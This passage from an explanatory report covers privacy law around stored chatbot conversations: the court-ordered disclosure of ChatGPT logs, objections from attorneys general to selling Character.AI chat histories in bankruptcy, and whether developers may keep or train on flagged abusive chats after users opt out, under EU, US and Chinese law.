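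In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. Most of the people who wrote them had nothing to do with the lawsuit, but the court could reach their conversations because they had left them in storage.

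### The sale of Character.AI's conversations

Bankruptcy can transfer stored conversations to a company that users never chose. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Two days later, a coalition of states told the court that any sale had to address safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that the states' filing only reserved their right to object.

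In November, 42 attorneys general used that right to oppose the sale of Character.AI chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). Users had registered more than 2.1 million of those accounts as belonging to minors. The Oregon Department of Justice objected that the buyer would have no obligation to protect the conversations (Duncan, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, 2026).

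Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that, according to the attorneys general, the data for sale linked each chat to a user's profile and included safety-screening risk scores for users the company had flagged. A buyer could then receive a risk score for someone the company had flagged by mistake. The company would have had less personal information to sell if it had unlinked old chats from profiles and deleted scores after review.

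The attorneys general also quoted a promise in Character.AI's privacy policy that the company did not sell personal information. Under American bankruptcy law, if a policy forbids transferring personal data to outsiders, either the sale must comply with the policy or the court must approve it after an independent privacy ombudsman is appointed. The court must also consider whether the sale would break other laws. But many policies allow transfers in a merger or bankruptcy, so a promise not to sell personal information rarely determines whether the data can be transferred.

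Buyers may also be hard to assess. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the only bidder disclosed before the auction had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it.

Character.AI planned to hold the auction on 1 December 2026. Excluding accounts registered to minors would meet part of the states' objection, but the sale might still include chats from children who registered as adults.

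### Can a developer keep an abusive conversation after the user refuses training?

Suppose two users have opted out of training. One asks a chatbot to help write a message telling a former colleague, "I know where you park, and I'll be there on Friday." The other calls the chatbot a worthless idiot because it miscounted the words in an essay. A safety system flags both conversations.

In the EU, the developer has a good argument for keeping the first conversation for a time. A user can refuse training without refusing protection against misuse, and if an opt-out stopped all safety storage, anyone planning abuse could opt out. The EDPB accepts that threat detection can be a legitimate interest. If the user objected under Article 21, protecting the colleague might also count as a compelling ground for keeping the conversation.

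The first argument against keeping flagged conversations for years is that the developer seems unlikely to need them that long. A flag doesn't prove wrongdoing, and a reviewer may need only days to dismiss a false alarm. The GDPR also gives special protection to information about criminal offences, which could restrict records that label someone a suspected offender. The EDPB warns that large-scale, indiscriminate data collection can make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves. People who confide in a chatbot about violent thoughts might stop doing so.

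If a user hasn't allowed training, using their conversation to train a misuse detector is harder to justify than storing it for an investigation, because the developer could use examples from people who allowed training or pay people to write them. The developer might reply that invented threats differ from real ones and that people who plan abuse may opt out more often. This argument would be reasonable if the developer had tested it, for example by showing that a detector trained without the opted-out conversations missed more real threats.

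The EDPB does not discuss this exact situation. The table applies its test to different uses of the two conversations:

| Use after the user opts out | Strength of the case under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Keeping the threat until someone reviews it | Strong, if the developer limits access and reviews it quickly |
| Keeping a confirmed threat to enforce a ban | Fairly strong, for a period that fits the risk |
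| Training a misuse detector on the threat | Uncertain; depends on whether other examples would work as well |
| Training the general chatbot on the threat as "safety research" | Weak; the purpose is vague and close to what the user refused |
| Keeping the insult for safety | Very weak; it threatens nobody |

The Commission's original Omnibus proposal could have changed the third row, because it included an unconditional right to object to AI training. A misuse detector is itself an AI system, so users might have been able to block its training as well. Under the member states' version, the developer could still argue that it had compelling grounds.

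In the United States, whether a developer may lawfully keep and train on a conversation depends more on what it told users. Anthropic tells users that a safety flag overrides an opt-out, so keeping a flagged chat is consistent with its stated terms. A developer that promised, without exceptions, never to train on an opted-out user's chats could be acting deceptively if it trained a detector on them. California's security exception could cover the threat to the colleague, but it probably wouldn't cover the insult.

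Chinese law separates storage from training more sharply. If a provider discovers that someone is using its service for illegal activity, the 2023 measures require it to keep records and report the matter to the authorities, but they contain no provision allowing it to train on those records without consent. A Chinese provider might therefore have to keep a record of a threat without having the right to train a detector on it.
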